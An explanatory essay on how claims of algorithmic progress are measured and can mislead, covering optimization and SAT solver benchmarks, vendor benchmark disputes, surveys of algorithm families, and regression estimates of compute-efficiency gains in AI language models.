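Suppose solver A takes 10 seconds on each of two problems and 100 seconds on two others, while solver B takes 100 seconds on each of the first two and 10 on the others. Overall they are equally fast. If a tester keeps only the problems that A solves within 50 seconds, A appears ten times as fast as B.

Benchmarks can mislead without anyone cheating. A problem qualified for the MIPLIB 2017 benchmark if at least one solver of the time could solve it within four hours and at least half of the solvers needed ten seconds or more. These rules are sensible for comparing current solvers, but they favor new solvers when the benchmark is used to measure progress since 2001, because the set excludes problems that no modern solver can solve but includes many that no old solver can. A set chosen by the same rules in 2001 would have included only problems that at least one old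 solver could solve. The finding that old solvers failed on 62% of the problems therefore partly reflects when the problems were chosen.

Benchmark sets chosen before the progress occurred avoid this bias. When MIPLIB 2003 appeared, 22 of its problems were easy (a good solver could finish them within an hour on an ordinary PC), 3 were hard and 35 had never been solved. *MIPLIB 2010* (Koch, Achterberg and colleagues, 2010) reports that by the end of 2010, 41 were easy, 15 were hard and 4 were still unsolved. The improvement was large even on problems chosen in advance, though faster PCs contributed to it.

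Libraries also omit some problems that users would like to solve, because people write models that current solvers can handle and rarely submit the ones they gave up on. This omission instead makes benchmarks understate progress, since a library without previously hopeless kinds of models can't show that a new solver handles them.

Benchmarks can also mislead because developers tune their solvers to them. Developers test each change on the public libraries, and over the years they keep the changes that help there. Koch and colleagues acknowledge "considerable tuning" on MIPLIB 2010 and 2017, which may have led them to overestimate progress. Changing only the settings can have a large effect. *MindOpt Adapter for CPLEX* (2023) describes a tool that automatically picks better settings for CPLEX 12.9. With it, CPLEX solved 232 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems, more than any other solver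 in the comparison. The preceding version, CPLEX 12.8, had solved 195 in a public test in 2018, though the two tests may have differed in machine and time limit. Settings that work this well on the benchmark may help much less on a company's own model.

### One set of speed-ups, several averages

Here are invented times for five problems:

| Problem | Old time (s) | New time (s) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
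| A | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| B | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| C | 500 | 100 | 5 |
| D | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| E | 10 | 0.01 | 1,000 |

The arithmetic mean of the speed-ups is (1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 1,000) ÷ 5, or about 204, and nearly all of it comes from problem E. The result also depends on whether the old time is divided by the new or the new by the old. The mean of the new time as a fraction of the old is 0.36, which suggests that the new program is only 2.8 times as fast.

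The geometric mean is the fifth root of 1 × 2 × 5 × 10 × 1,000, which is 10. Most researchers prefer it for ratios because it gives the same answer whichever solver is the baseline. However, it gives full weight to the thousandfold gain on E, where the user saved only ten seconds.

Solver developers therefore use the shifted geometric mean. For running times t₁ to tₙ and a shift s, it is

((t₁ + s) × (t₂ + s) × … × (tₙ + s))^(1/n) − s

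and s is typically 10 seconds. Adding 10 seconds to every time makes a fall from 10 seconds to 0.01 look like a fall from 20 to 10. For the five problems, the old program's shifted mean is 178.5 seconds and the new one's is 58.1, a speed-up of 3.1. With a shift of one second, which Koch and colleagues used, it would be 4.1. The shift makes little difference to gains on long runs. If E had instead fallen from 100,000 seconds to 100, also a thousandfold gain, the 10-second shift would have given a speed-up of 10.3.

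Total running time falls from 1,810 seconds to 400, a factor of 4.5. The same ten measurements can give speedups from 2.8 to 204, depending on how they are summarized. Total time is the right measure for a company that pays for computing by the hour, because it determines the bill. The geometric mean is better for describing a typical proportional gain, as long as the running times are long enough to matter.

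### The same problem in a different order

A MILP solver makes thousands of choices, such as which variable to branch on, by scoring the candidates and taking the highest. If two candidates tie, it may take whichever comes first in the file. Breaking the tie differently leads to different branches, then to different cuts and early solutions, until two runs on the same problem have little in common. Reordering the rows of a model has no mathematical effect but can change the running time enormously. So can a new random seed, an extra thread or another type of processor. Researchers call this performance variability.

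Koch, Achterberg and colleagues measured how much solving time varies with the order of a problem's rows and columns. They solved each of 67 problems 100 times with the open-source solver SCIP, shuffling the rows and columns each time. The slowest run took 1.29 times as long as the fastest on the least variable problem and 915 times as long on the most variable, nearly two hours compared with a few seconds. Solving all 67 in their original order took 45.1 hours. It would have taken 25.5 hours with the fastest order for each problem and about 172 with the slowest. When they solved one problem with different numbers of threads, adding a thread made the solver faster in 14 cases and slower in 17.

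Berthold (2019) reports a similar test of Xpress in slides for FICO, the company that owns the solver. Across ten random orders, the running time varied more than twofold on 118 of the 240 MIPLIB 2017 benchmark problems and more than tenfold on 30. Over the whole set, though, the best and worst orders differed by only 4%. Variability therefore has little effect on averages over hundreds of MILPs, but it is a serious problem for a claim about a single MILP. Real improvements are similarly uneven. One new solver version was about 30% faster overall on 87 problems but slower on roughly 40% of them, in one case by a factor of four.

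This noise becomes a bias when researchers select problems by one program's running times. Suppose two equally good solvers each take either 10 or 1,000 seconds on any problem, at random. A researcher selects the problems on which the first solver took 1,000 seconds. The second will take 10 seconds on about half of them, so its geometric mean is 100 seconds and it seems ten times as fast. If the researcher selects by the second solver's times instead, the first seems ten times as fast. Berthold therefore tells researchers never to separate easy from hard problems by a single baseline solver's times. The 528-fold speed-up of CPLEX 8.0 over version 5.0 was measured on problems selected this way, models that had taken version 5.0 more than 27 hours. Much of the gain must be real, but some of those models were probably slow in 1997 partly by chance.

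### Separating software from hardware

Dividing a total speed-up between software and hardware sounds easy, but the answer can depend on the order in which one changes them. Suppose the times for one problem are:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old software | 1,000 s | 50 s |
| New software | 40 s | 1 s |

The total speed-up is a factor of 1,000. Upgrading the machine first gives 20 from hardware and then 50 from software, while upgrading the software first gives 25 from software and then 40 from hardware. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the new software can use features of the new machine that the old software cannot, such as extra cores, newer processor instructions and more than 4 GB of memory.

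Koch and colleagues could test only three of the four combinations of old and new solvers and computers, because current solvers don't run on 32-bit computers from 2001. They measured the 50-fold software gain on the modern machine, so it includes any speedup from adapting solvers to modern hardware. Comparing the solvers on the Pentium III would probably have attributed less of the total speedup to software and more to hardware.

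The hardware factor also varies with the problem and with how busy the machine is. The modern processor raises its clock speed from 3.6 to as much as 4.7 GHz when only one core is working, and Koch and colleagues could not easily tell which speed it had used. They warn that variation of 25% or more in running times is not uncommon.

Memory can matter more than processor speed. The LP that took CPLEX 139 days in 2009 needed at least 256 GB of memory, which few computers had, so CPLEX had to keep data on disk. Modern software on a machine with 88 cores and 2 TB of memory solves the same model in 16.5 hours, about 200 times as fast. Because the hardware and the software both changed, nobody can say how much of the speedup came from the software.

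New software can also gain less than old software from new machines. Chipmakers now mostly add cores, and a MILP solver uses extra cores mainly to search several branches at once. If better cuts and presolve let the solver finish at the first node, there are no branches to divide among the cores. Koch and colleagues see a partial conflict between the directions in which hardware and algorithms are developing, and say this conflict did not exist in the past.

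GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) introduces MIPfeas, a benchmark that makes it even harder to separate software gains from hardware gains. It compares GPU-based heuristics, including those in Nvidia's cuOpt, with more traditional solvers on 233 MIPLIB 2017 problems. It scores them by the primal integral, which rewards finding good solutions early and requires no proof that they are the best. A program may do well on MIPfeas because of its algorithm, the GPU, or the easier task.

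### The virtual best solver

Koch and colleagues' 50-fold figure compares two "virtual best" solvers, imaginary programs that match the fastest real solver in their group on every problem. Such a program can be much better than any real product. When MIPLIB 2010 came out, every benchmark problem was solvable within an hour by at least one of the three main commercial solvers, but years passed before any single solver could meet that limit on all of them. In the experiments for MIPLIB 2017, the virtual best solver solved more problems in two seconds than the virtual worst solver did in four hours.

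A virtual best can hide progress that customers notice. Suppose old solver X takes 10 seconds on one problem and 1,000 on another, while old solver Y takes 1,000 and 10. A new product takes 10 seconds on both. Switching to it from X or Y gives a tenfold speed-up on average (geometric mean), but the virtual best of X and Y already took 10 seconds on both problems, so it shows no improvement.

Comparing the best run from each group can also exaggerate progress if the newer group is larger, because a larger group is more likely to include a lucky run. For MILPs, Koch and colleagues compared the best of six new runs (three solvers with two thread settings each) with the best of two old ones. If every run took either 10 or 1,000 seconds at random, the best of six would seem about three times as fast as the best of two, even with no improvement in the programs. Real solvers vary much less than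 that, so the difference in group size probably explains only a small part of the 50-fold gain.

### Vendors and Mittelmann's benchmarks

Hans Mittelmann has published comparisons of optimization software since the late 1990s. A small US National Science Foundation grant supported the work from 2000 to 2003, but the foundation did not approve a second. Mittelmann (2019), in *Benchmarking Optimization Software*, recalls that commercial developers then discussed paying for the benchmarks jointly. The developer of CPLEX was not in favor, and Mittelmann continued without funding.

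Vendors used the results in their advertising and could choose the measure that suited them. In 2009 Gurobi announced, citing Mittelmann's tests, that its version 2.0 was 1.3 times faster than competing systems on linear programs, 1.6 times faster at solving integer programs to proven optimality, and 7.4 times faster at finding a first feasible solution. The headline was "From 1.3 to 7.4 Times Faster". A vendor that did badly could also ask to be left out. After Mittelmann published a comparison of CPLEX and Xpress in 2007, the company that then owned Xpress asked not to be included. FICO later bought Xpress and asked to rejoin in 2010.

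The most serious dispute began at the 2018 annual meeting of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Gurobi claimed there that it was 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress on the new MIPLIB 2017 benchmark, and attributed the test to Mittelmann. But Gurobi had selected only 99 of the benchmark's 240 problems for the comparison. In Mittelmann's own 12-thread test of all 240, Gurobi was 1.48 times as fast as CPLEX and 2.01 times as fast as Xpress. Gurobi was still the fastest of the three, but its selection and scoring had greatly enlarged its lead. *MIP Benchmarking*, published by FICO, doesn't name Gurobi but also objects that FICO's competitor had presented PAR10 scores as speed factors.

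Gurobi apologized on the last day of the meeting and retracted the figures in full. It wrote that it had thought its selection was fair but now realized it was not, and that Mittelmann had only produced the log files. IBM, which owns CPLEX, and FICO nevertheless asked Mittelmann to remove their results from all the benchmarks, and he then removed Gurobi's too. CPLEX had appeared in 15 of the 22 benchmarks before the meeting, and Gurobi and Xpress in 13 each, but none of the three appeared in any afterward. FICO told its customers that public benchmarks were of limited value to them. Mittelmann also reports that IBM accused Gurobi of holding a CPLEX license for years while refusing IBM a Gurobi license, and that Gurobi made similar accusations against the others.

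Mittelmann's *Benchmarks for Optimization Software* records that Gurobi later rejoined but withdrew again in August 2024. In its announcement, Gurobi acknowledged that the benchmarks had been valuable in the past for demonstrating progress. Alibaba's solver MindOpt was also withdrawn on December 24 of that year.

CPLEX, Gurobi and Xpress had already withdrawn when Huang and colleagues found three Chinese solvers at the top for MILPs. The public tables show that the newcomers have overtaken the remaining competitors, but not whether they have overtaken the three best-known products. Users who want to know have to run their own tests.

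### Faster solving and larger problems

A solver that is 1,000 times as fast does not necessarily solve problems 1,000 times as large. The increase depends on how quickly the solution time grows with the size of the problem, n. Suppose the largest problem that a user can solve overnight has n = 100, and the solver then becomes 1,000 times as fast:

| Solution time is proportional to | Largest problem after the speed-up |
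|---|---|
| n | 100,000 |
| n³ | 1,000 |
| 2ⁿ | 110 |

In the last row, each additional unit of size doubles the time, so adding ten units cancels the whole gain. Branch-and-bound can behave like this in the worst case, because every extra yes-or-no decision may double the number of plans. In practice, size is a poor guide to difficulty. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues mention problems with 60 variables and 6 constraints that can be extremely hard for the best solvers, and others with over 100,000 variables that take less than a minute.

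More computing power has helped little with the hardest MILPs. Koch and colleagues found only 14 problems that took the old solvers between 2 and 24 hours, so a machine twelve times as fast would have let those solvers finish at most 14 more problems in two hours. Huang and colleagues cite a project that used up to 80,000 supercomputer cores and solved 14 previously unsolved problems from two editions of MIPLIB. Better algorithms made far more problems solvable, including the 149 that no old solver could finish in a day.

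A new algorithm can change how quickly the work grows with problem size. If an old method needs 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n and a new one needs 2^(n/2), the new method is about 1,000 times as fast at n = 20 and about a million times as fast at n = 40. This gain is scale-dependent, meaning the efficiency factor increases with the amount of computation. A test on small problems would therefore greatly understate the gain on large ones, and a test on large problems would overstate what users with small problems can expect.

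For LPs, solution time grows much more slowly with size, and users solve far larger models than they used to. In a 1999 study, the largest LP that Bixby and colleagues could handle on their machine had about 1.7 million variables. The largest in the Xpress developers' collection now has more than 200 million and takes about an hour and a half to solve. Koch and colleagues attribute this ability mainly to 64-bit computing, which removed the 4 GB memory limit, especially in combination with parallel barrier methods.

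### A checklist for claims of algorithmic progress

Published estimates of the total speed-up in solving MILPs, from hardware and software combined, differ widely. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues put it at about 100 million over the twenty years to 2010. Mittelmann's 2019 slides give a "historic" speed-up of one trillion without a start date or derivation. Koch and colleagues found a factor of 1,000 between 2001 and 2020.

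There are several guides for people who run such tests. Beiranvand, Hare and Lucet (2017), in *Best Practices for Comparing Optimization Algorithms*, go through the process step by step, and *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025) collects advice on experiments that select, configure or schedule algorithms. Someone reading another person's claim, about solvers or about anything else, can ask the following questions:

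1. Did both methods reach the same result, to the same precision? On one MIPLIB 2010 problem, some solvers reported an optimal value of −6.6556 and others −6.6528. None had made a mistake, because they tolerate rounding errors differently. A method that stops at a rough answer has done less work.
2. Who chose the test problems, and when? A set that someone fixed before the new method existed is the most convincing. If the claim covers only part of a standard set, the results for the full set should appear beside it.
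3. How many runs failed to finish, and how did the researchers count them? The number of problems solved should accompany any average.
4. Which average is it, and how widely do the individual results vary? A gain on one problem may be real but says little about the next.
5. Would the gain survive a reshuffled input or a new random seed? This matters most for small test sets and small improvements.
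6. Which machine did the researchers use, and could the old method take full advantage of it? If not, part of the software gain depends on the hardware.
7. Was the old method the best one available at the time, with equally careful settings? Koch and colleagues, who kept to default settings, concede that old solvers might have benefited more from tuning by hand.
8. Does the figure describe one product or the best of several? If it is the best of several, the old and new groups should be about the same size.
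9. Who did the measuring, and what were they selling? Gurobi's figures of 2.69 and 5.51 lasted only a few days because its competitors had the full results to compare them with.
10. At what scale did the researchers measure the gain? An efficiency factor from small problems or small computing budgets may be much too low, or too high, for large ones.

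## Software and hardware gains in other kinds of computation

Optimization solvers may be a poor guide to software in general, because they attracted attention partly for how quickly they improved. The most similar programs are satisfiability solvers, which also search through large numbers of yes-or-no choices. Researchers have tested old and new satisfiability solvers on old and new computers. They have also surveyed progress in games, physics simulation and more than a hundred textbook problems.

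### Old and new SAT solvers on old and new computers

The Boolean satisfiability problem (SAT) is to determine whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true. "A or B, but not both" is satisfiable, for example with A true and B false, whereas "A and not A" is not.

With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible combinations of values, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (Hecher, Fichte and colleagues, 2023) describes a breakthrough around 2000 that nevertheless made practical solving faster by orders of magnitude. When older solvers reached a contradiction, they mostly backtracked. Newer ones also work out which choices caused it and add a constraint that rules out the same combination for the rest of the search.

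Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three old and three new solvers on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III and on a 2019 computer with a 2.6 GHz Xeon. They used 200 problems drawn from competitions in 2009 and 2012, with limits of 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory per problem. The solvers finished the following numbers of problems:

| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
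|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| **Average, old solvers** | **53** | **80** |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| **Average, new solvers** | **94** | **191** |

New software on the old computer did slightly better on average than old software on the new computer. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers finished it, both combinations solved 124 problems. Two decades of software and hardware progress therefore contributed about equally on these problems.

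The average rose from 53 to 191 problems, an increase of 138 that a simple before-and-after test could not have broken down. The crossed design shows that new hardware alone added 27 problems, new software alone added 41, and the remaining 70 required both. New hardware therefore added 27 problems with the old solvers but 97 with the new ones. Koch and colleagues could not check for this effect in optimization because they had only three of the four combinations.

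Solvers differed widely in how much they gained from newer hardware. On a computer twenty years newer, Grasp solved only three more problems, while siege solved 56 more. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, was the best solver on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. Fichte and colleagues were not sure why, but suspected that its developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware. Fichte's team also left out some recent problem sets because many of the problems were too large for the 1999 computer. New solvers on new computers would probably have had an even bigger advantage on those sets.

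The experiment compares two periods, so it cannot show when the gains came. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran 24 solvers dating from 1992 to 2022, mostly competition winners, on the same type of computer. Newer solvers generally did better on all six sets of competition problems. Gains were small in most years, with a jump every three to five years. The team wanted to rebut a claim that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades.

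Biere and colleagues acknowledge that they help run the competitions or take part in them, and that developers train their solvers on past competition problems. Results from other uses are mixed. One study they cite tested solvers on a related task, satisfying as many constraints as possible, and found that winners from 2016 to 2020 improved on the much older MiniSat for only two families of problems. In another study, on a different task, the newer CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin.

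### Grace's review of six fields

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) reviewed SAT solving, game playing, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. It found that, overall, software gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains.

The evidence behind this range varies in quality. The best chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, perhaps half of that due to hardware. (Elo is a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.) But one major rating list switched to faster computers in 2008, just as a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took first place. Grace could separate the two effects only because other lists had kept their hardware unchanged. In factoring, the record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but record-setters' computing time had also risen about ten-thousand-fold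 since 1990, and Grace could not say how much of the progress was due to better methods. The physics figures came from a report that argued for funding such simulations.

Grace found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy in machine learning, apart from some recent progress in vision. The research group AI Impacts warns that this summary omits developments since 2013, an omission that matters most for machine learning.

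SAT offers a direct test of how much the choice of examples matters. Grace compared the best times, two years apart, on 189 problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The later time was on average 65% of the earlier one, a reduction of 19% a year. Times fell by 24% a year on problems that had first taken over 100 seconds, and by 9% a year on those that had taken less than a second.

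João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, collected examples to illustrate how fast solvers were improving. One problem took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, a gain of more than 16,000-fold in two years, compared with about 1.5-fold for the competition problems. The periods differ, and nobody recorded which computers Marques-Silva's times came from, but this cannot explain much of the gap. Grace's method also understates progress somewhat, because it gives too much weight to problems that a solver happened to finish unusually quickly in the first year.

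### Progress in 113 families of algorithms

Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson tried to avoid relying on famous examples by collecting problems presented as important in 57 textbooks. They grouped the algorithms for each problem into a family and searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements, which gave them 113 families with about eight algorithms each. They counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with problem size than that of earlier algorithms.

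One family solves the maximum subarray problem: given a list of n numbers, some of them negative, find the stretch of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. There are about n²/2 stretches, and adding up each one separately can take up to n steps, so the obvious method of 1977 needs about n³ steps. Keeping a running total as each stretch gets longer reduces this to about n². The gain is n³ ÷ n² = n, so it grows with the length of the list. At a billion steps a second, the times are roughly as follows:

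| Numbers in the list | n³ steps | n² steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 second | 0.001 seconds | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 32 years | 17 minutes | 1 million |
| 1 billion | 32 billion years | 32 years | 1 billion |

By contrast, a computer 1,000 times as fast divides every running time in the table by 1,000. Some gains in language models also grow with scale.

In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that needs only about n steps. It goes through the list once and decides at each number whether to extend the current stretch or start a new one. Jayson Lynch of MIT, quoted by the Computing Community Consortium (2024), calculates that going from n³ steps to n is a trillion-fold gain for a list of a million numbers. Hardware improved about 30,000-fold over 30 years. The software progress took five years, and no later method has scaled better with the length of the list, because any correct method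 has to read every number.

To compare families, Sherry and Thompson turned each total gain into a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (old steps ÷ new steps)^(1/t) − 1

where t is the number of years. If a family moved from n³ to n² over 40 years, the rate would be 19% a year for n = 1,000 and 41% for n = 1 million. They could calculate rates for 110 families, and compared them with a standard measure of processor performance from 1978 to 2017:

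| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

The median family kept pace with hardware only for problems with about a trillion elements. Just under half of the families improved little or not at all, even on large problems. But 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because an early method needed exponential time and a later one did not.

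Many algorithm families stopped improving because they had already reached the lowest possible growth rate. Rome, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?*, cite research that found this was true of 64% of the surveyed algorithms. They also found that the growth of memory use had not fallen in nearly 80% of 118 families.

However, the survey leaves out much practical progress. Sherry and Thompson excluded approximate and parallel methods, and they didn't count a move from one exponential method to another as an improvement, since both would be impractical on large problems in the worst case. That rule excludes better cuts in MILP solvers and the SAT breakthrough around 2000. The survey also ignored constant factors, which could make progress look too fast because some theoretically better methods are too cumbersome to use. Sherry and Thompson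 checked this by counting the steps of the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, and found that including constant factors made almost no difference.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) examined approximate methods for 118 problems. Finding the shortest tour of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can handle 100,000 stops in minutes and guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. But only about a fifth of the 118 problems had benefited substantially from approximation. Neural networks also give approximate answers, and Li and colleagues take this finding as a reason to doubt that AI will find reliable shortcuts for most problems.

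### Why software and hardware gains often look similar

The economist Robin Hanson asked in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* (2013) why two such different activities produce similar rates of progress. Large companies develop chips through tightly coordinated research, while many small groups develop algorithms and copy each other's ideas. Hanson considered four possible common causes:

- Both are digital technologies, which developers can analyze with unusual precision. But many other digital technologies improve more slowly.
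- Both kinds of developer use software tools, which keep improving. Accounts of the two fields rarely give these tools much credit.
- Better algorithms make each new generation of chips possible. Hanson had seen no evidence of this.
- Better hardware makes better algorithms possible. Researchers can test more ideas on faster machines, and methods with a high initial overhead become worthwhile as problems and computers grow.

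Hanson found the last explanation the most plausible. If it is correct, algorithms for a single processor core should improve more slowly now that individual cores are improving more slowly, while parallel algorithms should keep their pace. Restricting hardware would also slow software progress. MapleSat19's poor performance on the 1999 computer is consistent with new methods needing new machines, but Kadane's method did not need a fast computer.

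The similarity may also be weaker than it looks. Hanson counted growth rates within a factor of two of each other as similar. In one example, simulating many objects that attract each other, hardware improved by a factor of 10^7 over 30 years and software by 10^10. The yearly gains, 71% and 115%, meet that standard, but the totals differ a thousandfold. Many of Hanson's other examples were well-known successes, including the production-planning model behind the 43-million-fold claim. Sherry and Thompson's broader sample does not cluster around the hardware rate. Most of its algorithm families improved either very little or enormously, so the similarity partly reflects which cases people write about.

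### How far famous cases overstate the typical rate

Converting the software gains to yearly rates makes them easier to compare, although the researchers measured them in different ways:

| Case | Software gain per year |
|---|---|
| Production-planning model, 1988–2003 | 104% |
| CPLEX on MILPs, 1991–2007, multiplying the gains between versions | 90% |
| SAT competition problems, 2007–2011 | 24% |
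| Best MILP solvers, 2001–2020 | 22% |
| Median algorithm family, n = 1 million | 15% |
| Best LP solvers, 2001–2020 | 12% |

The production-planning model, the most famous case, improved by 104% a year, four to nine times the 12 to 24% rates of the last four cases. Over ten years, 104% a year compounds to a gain of about 1,200-fold, while the lower rates compound to 3- to 9-fold. Using the production-planning model to predict a typical decade of software progress would therefore overestimate it by a factor of more than 100. The lower rates somewhat understate progress in fields where old programs could not solve the hardest problems at all, but correcting for this would not eliminate such a large difference.

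Barnett's figure, a threefold yearly fall in the compute needed for a given AI result, would be a gain of 200% a year on this scale. That is almost twice the rate of the production-planning model and far above the typical rates in older fields, so the evidence for it has to come from measurements of AI models.

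## Trends estimated from released AI models

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in AI use models that developers have already released. Researchers record when each model appeared, how much compute its developer used and how well it performs, then infer how quickly the compute needed for a given performance has fallen. They rely on released models because comparing old and new methods directly would require training each model again from scratch, which is much more expensive than timing an old solver and a new one on the same computer.

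### The AlexNet comparison

The best-known early estimate comes from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the computation needed to train an image classifier to AlexNet-level accuracy fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. They retrained open-source versions of designs from those years, which was practical because image classifiers are small. They trained each one until its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet test pictures. To calculate the computation used, they multiplied the operations per picture by the number of pictures in the training set and the number of passes through it. The 44-fold saving means that efficiency doubled every 16 months, or grew about 1.7 times a year. Chips improving at the traditional pace of Moore's law would have gained 11-fold over the same seven years. The most efficient design needed 22 times fewer passes than AlexNet and half as many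 operations per pass.

Even this simple comparison depended on details of the training. AlexNet was trained for 90 passes through the data but reached 78.8% accuracy after 62. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also changed how the newer models' learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) declined during training, which often raised their measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4. They found faster gains in machine translation and two games, but were unsure how far any of these trends applied to other tasks.

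### Fitting capability to compute and date

Retraining the largest language models would cost far too much for most researchers, so they use regression, a statistical method for finding the formula that best fits a set of data. A simple version is

capability = a + k × ln(F) + g × t

where F is a model's training compute, t is its release date in years and ln is the natural logarithm. The fit determines the numbers a, k and g. The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute. The date effect g shows how much it rises per year among models with the same compute, and researchers interpret this as the effect of better software.

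To convert g into an efficiency factor, take two equally capable models released a year apart, the older trained with compute F₁ and the newer with F₂. Their capabilities are equal, so k × ln(F₁) = k × ln(F₂) + g, which gives

F₁ ÷ F₂ = e^(g/k)

If k is 0.2 and g is 0.22, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3, each year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied a more detailed version to models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted the next word in standard collections of text. They started from an established formula for a model's prediction error, L:

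L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain no matter how large N and D became, and the other letters are constants. The team represented progress by letting N and D grow at constant yearly rates in the formula, as if each parameter and each word of text became more useful over time. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two rates.

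Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues collected more than 400 models, of which about 231 had all the necessary data, and compared around 90 versions of the formula by how well they predicted models left out of the fit. The preferred version produced the halving time of about eight months cited earlier, which means that compute needs fell a little under threefold a year. The published paper gives a 90% interval for the halving time of about 2 to 22 months, equivalent to compute needs falling between 64-fold and 1.5-fold a year. The study deliberately leaves out post-training.

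### One trend, several rates

Regression works poorly when compute and release date rise together, as they do for leading models. If each model is both newer and larger than the last, the data cannot show which difference made it better. The estimate then depends heavily on the slope k.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale, because most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models score near 100%. It uses 1,324 scores to estimate a capability for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each benchmark. The estimates are 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale.

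Suppose their training compute grew fivefold a year, which raises ln(F) by 1.61. If k is 0.20, the extra compute accounts for 0.32 of the 0.55 units and software for the other 0.23, which means software efficiency grew about threefold a year. If k is 0.12, compute accounts for only 0.19 units and software for 0.36, which means efficiency grew about 20-fold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated the slope k from families of models that a developer had trained in the same way at different sizes. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta and each with four models. The slope was 0.18 for Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. With the average slope of 0.168 and a software gain of 0.297 units a year, the main estimate is e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 a year. The range across the families is 1 to 50. The team was suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong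 reason to exclude it.

Other reasonable choices gave different estimates. Fitting compute and date together, as in the simple formula above, gave 20 times a year. Estimating the slope from all models with known compute gave 2.7 to 3.5 times a year. This is probably an underestimate, because larger models also tend to have better software, so the slope includes some of the software's effect.

The same study estimates how quickly models would improve if training compute stopped growing. The main method gives 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. At that pace, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would take three and a half years.

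These formulas also assume that all developers have equally good software on any given date. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this could make the estimates much too high or too low. Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, concedes in an essay for Epoch AI that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than the estimate in one of the studies.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, dealt with part of this problem by adding a separate term for each major developer. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Because scores cannot exceed 100%, the formula predicts the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

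ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = a + k × ln(F) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Progress shared by all developers reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the reduction was roughly 3.5-fold per year. For a developer with fixed compute, the same progress doubles the odds of a correct answer, raising a score of 50% to 67%.

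Efficiency differed more between developers than it improved over time. By this measure, Microsoft used compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Among models from the same developer, there was a 41-fold gap in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles after adjusting for date. Such differences can easily look like progress in a trend drawn through a few record-setting models.

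Compute explained 80 to 90% of the performance of the top models, whose training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period. Software mattered much more for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a score of about 15% fell 50-fold, and shared and proprietary methods contributed about equally to that drop. The data end before GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, so compute may no longer dominate at the frontier.

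### Comparing models of equal capability

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried a more direct method that avoids estimating a slope. For each of ten narrow ranges of capability, they measured how quickly the lowest training compute of any model in that range fell over time. The yearly reduction varied from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold. They called the method "quite unreliable" and put it in an appendix, because each range had only 6 to 12 models.

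Estimating a trend from models released close together can produce absurd results. OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with a fifth of the compute. Repeating that gain every month would multiply efficiency by 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. The gap probably reflects a difference in efficiency that already existed between the two companies rather than a month of progress.

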